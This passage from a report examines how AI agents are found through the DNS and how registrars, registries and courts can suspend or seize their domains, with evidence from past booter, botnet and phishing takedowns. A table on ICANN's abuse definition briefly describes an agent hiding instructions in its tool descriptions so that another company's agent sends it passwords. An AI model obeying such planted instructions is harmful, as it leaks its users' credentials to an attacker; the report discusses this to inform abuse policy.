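Faster updates would also help people who want to stop an agent. Whoever runs a NANDA index could remove an entry, and clients that check the index each time would see the change without waiting for a TTL to expire. If the signed document is at an https address, the agent still depends on a domain name. Raskar has since suggested a hybrid. At an IETF session in Vienna on 21 July 2026, he asked how a system could let different parties maintain an agent's identity, its description and the running program, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). Each party could then withhold its own part.

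### Progress towards a standard, and actual use

The IETF was slow to take up the subject. In September 2025 it declined a request from Williams (2025) for a session on DNS-based discovery, titled *Facilitating AI Agent-to-Agent Discovery Through Existing Internet Protocols*. There was little agreement at the Vienna session, which was held to decide whether to form a working group. Eric Rescorla, who edited the current version of TLS, called the choice of the DNS a ["Comically premature question"] and thought discovery across the whole internet implausible. Steven Mih pointed out that many agents have no domain name and asked the group not to neglect them. All four proposals in the table would require the operators of those agents to get a domain name or use someone else's.

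The IETF formed the group anyway and approved its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), in October. The group will consider building a protocol on the DNS and its local-network variant. It will work on discovery within a local network, within an organisation and between parties that already trust each other. The charter excludes internet-wide search, the management of agents' identities and most questions of trust, so the group's first standard is unlikely to include anything like ANS's registry and certificates.

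On 28 October, the IETF's *Document Search* page listed 17 active drafts for the group, including AID and DAN. All came from individuals, and the group had adopted none of them. One, filed the day before, proposes common parameters for finding agents through the DNS and may bring some of the rival designs closer together.

Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS* reported in May 2026 that the two companies were promoting DNS-AID and ANS together and urging cloud providers to join them. Infoblox sells DNS products and GoDaddy is a registrar, so both, like Verisign, have a commercial interest in these proposals. Verisign has announced a royalty-free licence for DAN, according to Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues in *Proposed New DNS Resource Record Types for AI Agent Discovery*. The licence removes one possible obstacle for other developers, but DNS hosts would still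 have to support the new record types.

There is little evidence of use. The DNS-AID project offers working reference software, and its March 2026 documentation links to a public directory of agents published with DNS-AID. There appears to be no public count of agents that clients find through any of the four schemes. Researchers could make a partial count by querying a large sample of domains, because AID and the DNS-AID index use fixed names that anyone can look up. They would miss DNS-AID agents whose operators publish no index, and would need to test whether the agents they found still responded.

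## Suspending or seizing a domain name

Agent cards, login files and the proposed DNS records all depend on a domain, which the registrar or the registry can suspend, delete or help transfer to someone else. These measures differ in what clients see afterwards and in how the operator can get the name back.

### What each measure changes

Registrars and registries control domains partly through status codes, which are public labels on a domain's registration. ICANN's *EPP Status Codes*, a guide for domain holders, divides them into client codes, which the registrar sets, and server codes, which the registry sets and which take precedence.

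Suppose the registrar of example.com receives a complaint about the translation agent and suspends the domain. It tells the registry, Verisign, to set the code clientHold, and Verisign stops publishing the delegation of example.com in the .com zone. The DNS host's records don't change and the operator remains the registered holder, so the agent's name works again once the registrar lifts the hold.

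Verisign can do the same on its own with serverHold. Registrars can read this code but not change it, as Nominet's *EPP status reason product paper* explains for .uk domains. The operator therefore has to persuade the registry to remove it, usually through the registrar. If a domain has both codes, it stays out of the DNS until both are removed.

A hold affects only the DNS. The current registrar also has to set a transfer lock, clientTransferProhibited, to keep the operator from moving the domain to another registrar.

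Deleting a domain has a less predictable result. When a registrar asks the registry to delete a domain, it normally drops out of the DNS and enters a 30-day redemption period, during which the holder can pay to get it back. Five days after that period ends, the registry purges the registration and anyone can register the name. A stranger could then receive any requests the agent's clients still send. So a registrar that wants to keep a harmful agent's name out of use has reason to prefer a hold, at least until the registration expires.

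A seized domain name usually keeps working but leads somewhere else. The registrar can move the domain to another customer's account, or the registry can replace the name servers in the delegation. The new holder then chooses the DNS host and every record under the name.

| Measure | Who carries it out | Effect in the DNS | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| clientHold | The registrar | The registry stops publishing the delegation | The registrar |
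| serverHold | The registry | The registry stops publishing the delegation | The registry |
| Deletion | The registry, at the registrar's request | The delegation disappears, and after about 35 days anyone can register the name | The registrar, during the first 30 days |
| Seizure | The registrar or the registry, often under a court order | The delegation leads to the new holder's name servers | The new holder, or a court |

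### A hold on the translation agent

Suppose Verisign removes the delegation of example.com at noon on a Monday. The .com zone has long given its delegations a TTL of 172,800 seconds (48 hours), which anyone can check with a DNS query. Whether a client can still resolve the name after the removal depends on its resolver.

A resolver with nothing stored queries the .com servers, which reply that the name does not exist, so its users can't find the agent from the first minute of the hold. A resolver that stored the delegation at 11:00 that morning may use it until 11:00 on Wednesday, 47 hours after the hold. Until then, it can fetch the agent's address every five minutes from the DNS host, whose records have not changed. If a resolver stored the delegation just before noon, its users can find the agent for up to 48 hours and five minutes after the hold.

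A rough estimate shows how an agent with many users would fade. Busy resolvers fetch the delegation again soon after the old copy expires, so on Monday at noon the ages of their copies are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 48 hours. If *t* is the number of hours since the hold, the share of these resolvers that can still find the agent is about

1 − *t*/48

An estimated three quarters of the resolvers that had stored the delegation still have it after 12 hours, and half still have it after a day. The real share is probably lower, because some resolvers discard records early and others use the DNS host's own copy of the delegation, which often has a shorter TTL. An obscure agent disappears sooner because few resolvers have stored its delegation.

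The DNS host could make the agent's name fail within five minutes by deleting the address record. An urgent complaint may therefore do more good at the DNS host than at the registrar. However, deleting the record works best combined with a hold, because an operator who still controls the registration can switch to another DNS host, and switching doesn't help while the domain is on hold.

Neither measure closes a connection that is already open or stops a client that has the agent's IP address in its settings.

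### Withdrawn names that still resolve

Researchers have twice found ways to keep a withdrawn name working after every TTL should have expired. Both methods exploit how resolvers update their stored delegations. In 2012, a team tested 19,045 resolvers open to anyone and found more than 93 per cent vulnerable. A week after the withdrawn names' TTLs had expired, over 70 per cent of the resolvers still found the names, which the team called ghost domains.

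Software developers dealt with that flaw, but in 2023 *Ghost Domain Reloaded*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, described a new attack with the same effect. The researchers studied eight DNS programs and 41 well-known public resolvers, and found all the public resolvers vulnerable, including those of Google and Cloudflare. In a larger test of about 210,000 resolvers, more than 25 per cent could still resolve the name a month after it was withdrawn and the TTL ended.

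Seven software providers and 15 resolver operators confirmed the problem, and some had begun to publish patches by the time the paper appeared. Li and colleagues note that the attack does not violate any DNS specification, and call for a standard on how to withdraw a name securely. Without one, each developer has to decide what to change.

These figures describe domains that someone deliberately kept resolving. If the translation agent's operator does not do this, resolvers should drop the name within about two days. The percentages are also of resolvers, not users, and a single large public resolver may have more users than thousands of small ones. There appears to be no newer measurement, so it is unclear how much of the 2023 problem remains.

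### What a seizure adds

A seizure lets someone else answer in the agent's place. With the translation agent, it would go roughly like this:

1. Verisign publishes a delegation with the new holder's name servers. Resolvers switch to them as their stored copies expire, so for up to two days some clients reach the operator's machine and others reach the new holder's.
2. The new holder creates an address record for translate.example.com that leads to its own machine.
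3. It asks a CA for a certificate. The CA tests control of the name, and the new holder passes. With an automated CA, this takes minutes.
4. Clients look up the name, accept the certificate and send their requests as usual.

The new holder can read everything in those requests, such as contracts or medical letters that customers want translated. The holder also receives the access tokens that clients attach. Most tokens work for whoever has them, and the original agent is still running at its old IP address, so the new holder could try the tokens there until they expire or the login company cancels them. MCP ties a token to one server, which should make it useless elsewhere. Losing a long-lived key that a customer uses for several services would be more serious.

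An authority that has lawfully seized a harmful agent's domain can use it to show clients a warning, identify victims or collect evidence. If the agent fetches its instructions from a server under the domain and accepts them without a signature, the authority might even be able to send it a command to shut down. This is the closest that control of a domain comes to stopping the program, but the authority would be operating software on another person's machine and may need separate legal permission to do so. The authority could also receive password-reset emails for the agent's accounts with other companies, and may need separate permission to use them.

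Customers who did nothing wrong also send their data to the new holder. A cautious authority could reduce this by not publishing an address for the agent's endpoint, or by refusing requests without storing them, but it would then learn less about who used the agent.

Thieves who take over a domain gain the same powers. In April 2026, an attacker impersonated a member of the team behind eth.limo, a web gateway for blockchain names, and persuaded its registrar, easyDNS, to start an account recovery. According to ForkLog's *Eth.limo Regains Domain Control After easyDNS Breach* (2026), the attacker then changed the domain's name servers.

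On 10 November, attackers tricked the registrar Namecheap into handing over the domain of Across, a service that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains. Visitors to the usual address reached a page that prompted them to approve transfers out of their wallets. The security firm GoPlus estimated the losses at $350,000, as reported in The Block's *Crosschain protocol Across restores systems after domain hijack* (2026). Across received an alert within 15 minutes. Cloudflare, the DNS host, later made the page unreachable by removing the domain's records. Across recovered the domain the next day with Namecheap's help.

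People had to approve those transfers, but an agent's client might send its token to an impostor without human approval, since the domain name would be correct and the certificate valid. Clients that have stored the operator's card-signing key can detect a replacement card, but only if they check signatures.

### What ICANN requires

ICANN's contracts with registrars and registries have contained a duty to act against certain kinds of abuse since 5 April 2024. ICANN's *Advisory* on the new terms defines DNS abuse as five things:

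- **Malware** is malicious software that runs on a device without the user's consent.
- **Botnets** are groups of infected computers under an attacker's remote control.
- **Phishing** tricks a victim into revealing sensitive information.
- **Pharming** redirects users to fraudulent sites, typically by tampering with the DNS.
- **Spam** counts only when it delivers one of the other four.

A registrar that has actionable evidence of such use must promptly do what is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt it. Evidence is actionable if the registrar can reasonably determine from it that the abuse is happening. A screenshot of a fake bank page with its full URL is one example. A registry must at least pass its evidence to the registrar or, if it considers it appropriate, act itself.

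ICANN sets no deadline. In one of its examples, a registrar takes two business days to put a hold on a five-day-old domain that imitates a bank's login page. ICANN says the times in its examples are illustrative and that imminent harm may call for faster action.

Evidence about an agent may be harder to provide than a screenshot of a web page. A registrar's investigator can open a web page, but may need an account to call an agent and may then get harmless answers. Alvarez and Hughes, in *Moving Beyond Associated Domain Checks*, describe a similar problem with ordinary domains. Criminals use some of them for only an hour or two, and the registrar then finds a bland page and takes no action. A log of the agent's requests and replies would probably be better evidence, although the registrar would have to judge whether it is genuine.

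ICANN (2024) reports that its enforcement led registrars to suspend 2,528 domains and disable 328 phishing sites in the first two months of the new rules. These figures don't include action that registrars took unprompted. ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) describes a more active approach, in which ICANN would select registrars and registries where abuse is concentrated or slow to end and review their conduct without waiting for a complaint.

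A registrar that finds one abusive domain doesn't currently have to check the customer's other domains. In August 2026, an ICANN policy group separately proposed requiring such checks. An operator with ten harmful agents under ten domains could then lose all ten domains after one complaint, if the registrar found evidence against each. CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* reports that commenters mostly supported the proposal. Several insisted that a link between two domains should justify an investigation but not a suspension, because unrelated customers may share infrastructure or choose similar names.

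People already disagree about how much evidence a suspension needs. The consulting firm Interisle found that 8.5 million (10 per cent) of the 85 million generic domains registered in 2025 were on security companies' blocklists. (Generic domains are those under endings such as .com, which don't belong to a country.) Aaron reports in *Cybercriminals are Driving Significant Domain Name Market Demand* that registrars and registries suspended only small percentages of the listed names in Interisle's case studies.

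Christian Dawson, who heads a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, objects in CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn't, About DNS Abuse* that many listings fall outside ICANN's definition. He argues that blocklists suit decisions that are easy to reverse, such as filtering an email, but that taking down a whole domain requires stronger evidence. Aaron (2026) replies in *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse* that Interisle did not want registrars to suspend every listed domain automatically, and that the lists are useful indicators. The two positions are compatible if a listing prompts the registrar to investigate. But Dawson is right that the 10 per cent can't be treated as a count of domains that registrars were contractually required to suspend.

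### Whether a harmful agent fits the definition

ICANN wrote its definition with websites, emails and infected computers in mind. Applied to agents, it gives mixed results:

| What the agent does | DNS abuse? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leads people to a false login page on its domain | Yes | This is phishing |
| Gives clients a program that secretly takes control of their machines | Yes | This is malware |
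| Uses its domain to direct infected computers | Yes | This is a botnet |
| Sends false invoices and asks for payment | Unclear | Phishing means obtaining information, and the agent asks for money |
| Hides instructions in its tool descriptions so that another company's agent sends it passwords | Unclear | The result resembles phishing, but the definition's examples all involve people |
| Breaks into computers without installing software | Probably not | The definition does not cover hacking in general |
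| Publishes threats or false rumours | No | These are harms of content |

The invoice agent might still qualify if it also collected bank details, or if its emails linked to malware. The hidden instructions are a harder case because the definition of phishing mentions fraudulent emails and copycat websites, which a program may never encounter. A registrar could reasonably decide either way until ICANN gives an example that involves agents.

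The duty also applies only if the domain itself serves the abuse. An agent might break into computers from a bare IP address while its domain hosts only an accurate agent card. A hold would then do little to stop the break-ins, and the registrar could argue that the domain is not being used for abuse.

ICANN's rules set a minimum, and Dawson notes that ICANN is not allowed to make policy on content. Someone complaining about an agent that harasses people or gives dangerous advice has to rely on the registrar's own terms, the law or the hosting company.

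### Ten domains on hold within seconds

A case from October 2026 gives a rough idea of how fast a registrar can act and how long the decision may take. On the evening of Friday 30 October, attackers hijacked twelve cryptocurrency sites, all registered through Name.com, and added code designed to empty visitors' wallets. The Block used public records and posts on X to reconstruct the events, here in US Eastern time:

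- **9:10 p.m.** A user reported that the site of Flap, a company that launches crypto tokens, seemed compromised.
- **10:54 p.m.** The security firm Blockaid warned about Flap and a second site, Kintsu, and soon afterwards named ten more.
- **11:51 p.m.** Another user pointed out that the sites seemed to share a registrar.
- **12:27 a.m.** Name.com asked two users to fill in its abuse form.
- **8:32 a.m.** Ten of the twelve domains went on clientHold within seconds of each other.
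- **Late morning.** The holds were gone, and the domains had transfer locks instead.

The holds came 11 hours and 22 minutes after the first report and about nine and a half hours after Blockaid's first warning. Name.com has not explained the delay, but since all ten holds took effect within seconds, it probably came from noticing the problem, checking it and deciding what to do. The response was quick compared with the two business days in ICANN's example, but still slow for the victims. The Block traced about $138,000 in funds stolen from them.

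The sites used several DNS hosts, including Cloudflare, Vercel and Name.com, so no single DNS host could have stopped the whole attack. Name.com was in a position to stop it because every domain was registered there. Having all the domains at one registrar may also have helped the attackers, but the cause of the attack remains unconfirmed. Some of the affected companies blamed Vercel, which sells domains through Name.com, and one developer said Name.com had denied responsibility.

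The domains of Flap and Kintsu never went on hold. Kintsu restored its site but warned that stored DNS answers could still send visitors to the attackers' page for a while, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacking Campaign Targets 12 Cryptocurrency Sites as Registrar-Level Compromise Investigated*. The holds on the other domains lasted about three hours, and a resolver that had stored the attackers' records could likewise have kept using them the whole time.

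### A registrar's own terms

A registrar can also suspend a domain for reasons unrelated to abuse if its customer contract allows this. These contracts often protect the company from the consequences. For example, Vercel's *Domain Name Registration and Services Terms* make the customer cover claims arising from reasonable action Vercel takes in a domain dispute.

CNews' *Россиянин с боем вернул себе домены, которые Запад отобрал у него* (2026) reports a Russian software developer's story, which he told on Telegram, of how Namecheap suspended his main domain. On 15 January 2026, Namecheap wrote that it was ending service to customers from Russia because of the geopolitical situation, and gave him 72 hours to move his domains to another registrar. A week later it closed his account, put his main domain, which he had paid for until November, on hold with a transfer lock, and refunded $14.18.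 He also lost the email and other services that depended on the domain.

Namecheap put a second domain on hold but sent him the code needed to transfer it. He said the hold made the code useless. ICANN describes a hold as affecting only the DNS, so the closed account may have been what prevented the transfer.

After Namecheap's staff refused to help, the developer complained to ICANN and to the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. A few days later, Namecheap told him it had reviewed his case, and it restored his account and domains. The timing suggests that the complaints worked, but this is the developer's own version of events, and the Namecheap message he quotes gives no reason for the change.

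The translation agent's operator could face the same treatment even if nobody had complained about the agent. A registrar might end service to a whole country or stop serving AI agents. An operator with enough warning can transfer the domain to another registrar and keep the agent at the same name.

### Courts and claimants

A court can order a registrar or registry to put a domain on hold or hand it over. In an American criminal case, investigators typically show a judge evidence that the domain helped someone commit a crime, obtain a warrant and serve it on the registrar or registry. The holder may learn of this only when the name stops working, and has to contest the seizure afterwards. In a civil case, a company that the agent has harmed can ask for a similar order, sometimes before the other side can respond.

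Trademark owners can use a cheaper arbitration procedure, the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, which ICANN requires for generic domains. A panel can cancel a domain or transfer it to the trademark's owner if the name imitates the mark and the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A bank could use this against an agent whose domain name resembles its own, but not against an agent at an unrelated domain such as example.com, even if that agent did serious harm.

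A court's reach depends largely on where the company that controls the record does business. Verisign is American, so an American court can order it to change a .com delegation even if the operator and the registrar are both abroad. A court in the registrar's country can give orders to the registrar. An agent with a .com name may therefore be subject to courts in two countries where its operator has no presence.

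### Country domains

ICANN's abuse rules apply to generic domains, while each country or territory decides how to run its own domain. Many AI companies use .ai, which belongs to Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean. Anguilla's government sets the policy for .ai, and Identity Digital, the American company that owns Name.com, has been the technical operator since 2025. Someone who wants to stop an agent under .ai can still complain to the domain's registrar, but cannot rely on ICANN's definition of abuse or its enforcement.

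ICANN has less control over .su, the former Soviet domain. A subsidiary of the Russian state telecommunications company Rostelecom has run it since 2009. ICANN's technical arm gave notice in February 2025 that it planned to phase out .su, by default in 2030. But CircleID's *Thirty-Five Years Later, Moscow Comes Looking for the Soviet Union's Domain* notes that ICANN can't make the Russian registry stop answering queries. It can only remove .su from the root, which would cut off more than 100,000 domains to stop the few that cause harm.

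Since 1 September 2026, Russia has required anyone registering, renewing or transferring a .su domain, or editing its DNS records, to first prove their identity to the state. If an agent's operator can't do so, the agent may stay at its old address for a time, but the operator can't move it to another machine by changing the DNS and will lose the name when the registration expires.

An American court has little influence over a .su registration, but it can order any American company that hosts the agent or its DNS records to stop. When a harmful agent uses a foreign country-code domain, such an order may be the only practical way to act against it.

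### Shared domains and mistakes

A registrar can suspend only the whole of example.com, so a hold aimed at the translation agent would also stop the operator's website, email and any other agents under the domain. If the domain belongs to a hosting platform, the hold would also disrupt customers who have nothing to do with the agent.

ICANN asks registrars to weigh this harm before they act. It gives the example of a car dealership whose domain also carries company email and the sites of several franchisees. Someone uses one franchisee's subdomain for phishing, apparently without the company's knowledge. The registrar leaves the domain alone and tells the company to remove the phishing page by a set date. An agent that an intruder has planted on a company's server would call for the same treatment. So would a harmful agent on a platform, because the platform can remove a single customer.

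This approach depends on the domain holder being honest and reachable. If the holder ignores the message, the registrar must either leave the harmful agent online or place a hold that hurts everyone else under the domain. ICANN says to compare the harm from the abuse with the harm from the suspension, but gives no formula for making the choice.

Registrars also make mistakes, or leave customers unable to find out what happened. In the forum post *Domain purchased via Vercel stuck on clientHold*, a customer describes buying science-agent.org through Vercel in October 2025 and finding it on hold. The registrar was Name.com, where the customer had no account. Unconfirmed contact details are a common reason for a hold, but the customer found no warning or request to confirm them in Vercel's settings or by email. This is one person's account and the hold may have been justified, but a customer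 who buys through a reseller may not know whom to ask.

The status code doesn't show why a domain was suspended. Nominet plans to attach reasons to the codes for .uk domains and hopes for a wider standard that would let registries publish them. An agent's clients get even less information. Their resolvers report only that the name does not exist, so the clients can't tell whether the cause was a police action or an unpaid bill.

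Operators have no single body to appeal to, but they can ask the registrar to reconsider, complain to ICANN or a consumer authority, or go to court. The Name.com holds lasted about three hours, but the Russian developer was without his domains for days. An operator might lose its customers in that time. Someone could try to damage a competitor's agent this way by filing a convincing false complaint.

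There appears to be no public count of wrongful suspensions. CircleID's *ICANN's New Data Sharpens the Picture of DNS-abuse Enforcement* notes that ICANN's published figures separate allegations from complaints its staff could act on, and malicious registrations from hijacked domains. In September 2026, the group that represents internet providers at ICANN asked it to measure false positives, appeals and reinstatements under the proposed checks on customers' other domains. Those numbers would be the first real indication of how often registrars suspend the wrong domain.

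## What past domain takedowns achieved

ICANN's figures count suspended domains, but they don't show what the operators did next. Nobody appears to have studied this for AI agents. The closest evidence comes from websites that sell cyberattacks, whose customers are mostly people, and from botnets, whose clients are programs. The comparison is imperfect because many of these operators had prepared to lose their domains.

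### Websites that sell attacks

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Much of the traffic comes through reflectors, badly configured machines that answer a small forged request with a much larger reply to the victim.

On 19 December 2018, the FBI announced three arrests and the seizure of 15 booter domains. Seven booters went offline at once. The other domains were duplicates or belonged to booters that were not running. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured the effect with records from decoy reflectors that log attacks, and compared these with the totals that booters publish about themselves. They modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 as

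expected attacks = exp(trend + season + *β*)

where *β* applies only in the weeks after a particular event. For the FBI's seizure, *β* was −0.393. Since exp(−0.393) is about 0.675, attacks were roughly a third lower than the model would otherwise predict. The effect lasted ten weeks.

The effect was smaller when police took down a single booter. In April 2018, they seized the domain of Webstresser, then the largest booter, and arrested its alleged administrators in four countries. Attacks fell by 21 per cent for three weeks, but attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation. An operator in custody can't restart the service right away, but this case shows that arrests don't guarantee a lasting effect. Collier and colleagues leave open whether a takedown needs them.

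The longest effect came after the online forum HackForums closed its section for booter advertisements in October 2016. Attacks fell by 30 per cent for 13 weeks, though no domain was seized. Customers had used the section as a directory to find and compare booters. Police had arrested the alleged operators of vDOS, a large booter, seven weeks earlier, so the closure may not explain the whole fall. Still, the result suggests that removing a harmful agent from a popular agent registry could matter as much as a hold on its domain, if most clients start their search in that registry.

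*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found less benefit from the FBI's seizure. It compared traffic at a large internet exchange and two internet providers over the 30 and 40 days before the seizure with traffic over the same periods after it. At the exchange, traffic to one type of reflector fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level over the 30-day period. But neither the traffic reaching victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly. The seizure had removed the booters' websites but left the reflectors online for other attackers.

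Part of the disagreement may come from seasonal changes. Collier and colleagues point out that four months of data can't separate these from the effect of a seizure, whereas their model covers almost three years.

At least one seized booter was active at a new domain within three days. Its operator had registered the new domain in June and left it unused until the seizure. Customers' old logins still worked there, so the seizure had probably not included the customer database. Another booter returned under a similar name in March, when the number of attacks began to rise again.

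### The same booters, seized twice

A larger operation began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Another 13 domains followed on 5 May 2023. Police redirected the seized domains to a page run by researchers, who counted the visitors. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) combines these counts with four sets of attack records and with messages from the booters' Telegram channels.

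| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters affected | 48 | 11, of which nine had lost domains in December |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to return | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Seized domains registered in the US | 88 per cent | 69 per cent |

The December seizure drove 23 operators out of business, at least under their old names. Two of them openly gave up and tried to sell their domains and source code or looked for freelance work. The operators who returned were more committed and better prepared. By May they could start using a new domain within hours, and fewer of them relied on American companies.

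Most of the replacement domains in December kept the booter's name and changed only the ending (from .com to .net, for instance). Operators announced the new domains on Telegram, but they received 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones.

The victims gained less than these figures suggest. Attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent after the December seizure but recovered within about six weeks, and the May seizure had no clear effect. The two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both operations, and new ones replaced many of those that had gone. A harmful agent could likewise lose most of its customers after a hold, but this would help victims little if other agents offer the same service.

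Multiplying each fall by its duration gives a rough measure of how many weeks' worth of ordinary attacks each event prevented:

| Event | Domains seized | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, 2016 | None | 30 per cent | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Webstresser, 2018 | 1 | 21 per cent | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| FBI seizure, 2018 | 15 | 32 per cent | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
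| First wave, 2022 | 49 | 20 to 40 per cent | Up to 6 weeks | Up to 2.4 |
| Second wave, 2023 | 13 | No clear effect | – | – |

These totals are approximate, and the 2022 total is probably too high. Two of the four sets of attack records also show a significant fall around Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable seizure, so part of the 2022 fall may have been seasonal.

### Botnets with spare names

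Many of the infected computers in a botnet look up domain names to find the servers that control them. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that checks whether a takedown covers all of a botnet's domains. The system takes the known domains and the IP addresses they have pointed to, then searches an internet provider's old DNS records for other domains that pointed to the same addresses. It also runs the malware on a test machine, makes the usual servers appear unreachable and records what the malware tries next. Some malware keeps trying the same addresses, while other malware generates a list of new domain names or contacts other infected computers directly.

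The researchers found that some past takedowns had missed domains that were probably malicious. They also examined 45 botnets active at the time and concluded that 42 could probably be disabled through the DNS alone. They assumed that registrars and registries would cooperate, and nobody carried out the 42 takedowns to test the prediction. The criminals behind Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 computers, bribed a registrar to give them back control of their domains.

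Taking down servers but leaving their domains active can also fail. When McColo, a hosting company that served many criminals, went offline, spam fell by about two thirds, but it later returned to its old level as the botnets moved to other hosts. A botnet operator who still controls a domain can direct infected computers to a new server by changing a DNS record. The operator of a harmful agent could move it to a new server in the same way.

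On 30 November 2016, authorities completed a four-year investigation of Avalanche, a criminal hosting service, with five arrests. They also took 260 servers offline and suspended more than 800,000 domains, according to *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues, 2020). Much of the malware on Avalanche generated its own domain names, sometimes up to thousands a day. An infected computer tried them all, so its controller had to register only one to reach it.

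Researchers had worked out how the malware generated these names, so investigators could list them in advance. Registries then blocked the unregistered ones. The authorities repeated this every year and dealt with more than 4.3 million domains over four rounds. In January 2020, infected computers at more than two million IP addresses were still trying to reach Avalanche. Anyone who obtained one of these domains might have been able to control some of those computers, so the authorities had to keep blocking names years after the arrests.

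Some of the generated names matched those of legitimate websites. In the 2017 round, investigators judged 1,397 of 2,542 registered domains (55 per cent) harmless. Le Pochat and colleagues developed a model that sorts most of these domains automatically and leaves the hardest ones to people. It was 97.6 per cent accurate on the 2017 and 2018 rounds and reduced the manual work in 2019 by 76.9 per cent.

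An ordinary agent's domains should be much easier to find, because its agent card lists its endpoints. But an operator who expects a takedown may have registered a spare domain that isn't listed anywhere.

### Phishing and services that resell AI

Speed matters more for phishing than for most booters, because a phishing site may be in use for only an hour or two. If a site deceives people at a steady rate for *H* hours and the hold takes effect after *R* hours, the hold prevents a share of the harm equal to

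1 − *R*/*H*

or none at all if *R* is greater than *H*. A hold after nine and a half hours, as in the Name.com case, would prevent about 80 per cent of the harm from a site that would have run for two days, but nothing in the case of a two-hour site. Cached DNS answers reduce the benefit further.

Acting against the supplier can avoid some of this delay. In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had used a court order to seize 338 websites linked to RaccoonO365, a subscription service that sold criminals tools for stealing Microsoft passwords. Since many customers used the same service, one legal action could disrupt them all. But the number of seized sites doesn't measure how much phishing stopped, or for how long.

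Microsoft used a similar approach earlier that year against Lumma, malware that steals passwords and other sensitive information. Hickman reports in *Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit takes global action against Lumma malware* that Microsoft seized, or helped suspend or block, about 2,300 domains. The US Department of Justice took over Lumma's central command structure, so the takedown did not depend on the domains alone.

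The clearest case involving an AI service is Storm-2139, Microsoft's name for a network that resold access to AI models using keys stolen from customers. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three groups: creators who wrote tools for abusing the AI services, providers who adapted and sold the tools, and users who generated material with them. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia.

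A court let Microsoft seize aitism.net, a website that apparently played a key part in an LLMjacking scheme, according to Masterhacks' *Microsoft expone a los hackers de LLMjacking detrás del esquema de abuso*. Microsoft says the initial lawsuit also helped it learn how the network operated. It is unclear how much of the trade continued elsewhere.

Storm-2139 needed working keys as well as a website. Its operators could have opened a new site within hours, but customers would have had little to buy there if Microsoft had cancelled the stolen keys and the network could not steal more. A company that supplies an agent's language model can likewise cut the agent off, whatever domain it uses.

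In May 2026, Microsoft also combined a seizure with limits on its own services against Fox Tempest, a group that abused digital signatures rather than selling AI. These signatures help computers recognise trustworthy software, so abusing them made malicious programs more likely to escape detection. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports that the company seized the group's online infrastructure and took steps to limit its use of Microsoft's signing service. A new domain alone would not have restored the group's access to that service.

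### How clients find a replacement

Booter customers could find a new site through an operator's Telegram channel or switch to another booter they already knew. About a quarter of the IP addresses that visited the seized domains visited more than one. Search engines became less useful after Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) asked Google to remove booters from its results, and a large site that listed booters closed after the first wave of seizures.

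The NCA also set up fake booters, which told people who registered that they had reached a police site. These sites received about 7,000 visits in two months. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, the aim was to make customers suspect that the next booter might also belong to the police. A client searching for a replacement agent may similarly find an impostor.

Some of the seized booters also had software clients, which ordered attacks through a programming interface. Vu and colleagues recorded about 1,400 sessions a day from these clients at first, but fewer than 300 within a week. Most of the clients' owners had probably noticed and either changed the settings or stopped the program. Months later, one seized domain was still receiving hundreds of requests a day that used a single access key. The researchers suspect they came from a reseller who had not noticed the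 seizure.

The infected computers in Avalanche kept calling the old addresses for years because their owners generally didn't know about the malware and had no reason to update it. The effect of a takedown therefore depends on whether someone maintains the program, and not only on whether a person or a program is using the address. A maintained program can move to a new address fairly quickly, while a neglected one may call the old address indefinitely.

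When an AI agent's domain is taken down, a client with a fixed URL fails until someone changes its settings. A client whose copy of the agent card includes an endpoint on another domain may switch to it automatically. One that consults an agent registry before each task can find the agent's new address if the registry has accepted the change. A client that is itself an AI agent might search for another service, as a person would, but it could easily choose a competitor.

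### What a new name would cost

Suppose the registrar puts example.com on hold by mistake and does not respond to the translation agent's operator, who decides to move the agent to example.org. Of the agent's 200 customers, 120 have its URL in their settings, 50 look it up in an agent registry each time, and 30 already have a second endpoint for it on another domain.

The figures below are assumptions for illustration. A domain costs $15, an hour of anyone's work costs $60, and each customer needs half an hour to change and test the URL.

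| Task | Who does it | Work | Cost | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register the domain and set up its DNS records and certificate | Operator | 2 hours | $135 | Hours |
| Register the new address with the login company | Operator | 1 hour | $60 | Hours |
| Create entries in the MCP registry and three agent registries | Operator | 4 hours | $240 | Hours or days, depending on the registries |
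| Change the URL in 120 customers' settings | Customers | 60 hours | $3,600 | Days or weeks |

The operator spends $435 in total, but the customers spend more than eight times as much. Some may find it easier to switch to a competitor. If the 120 customers each pay $10 a day and take an average of ten days to return, the operator also loses $12,000 in revenue.

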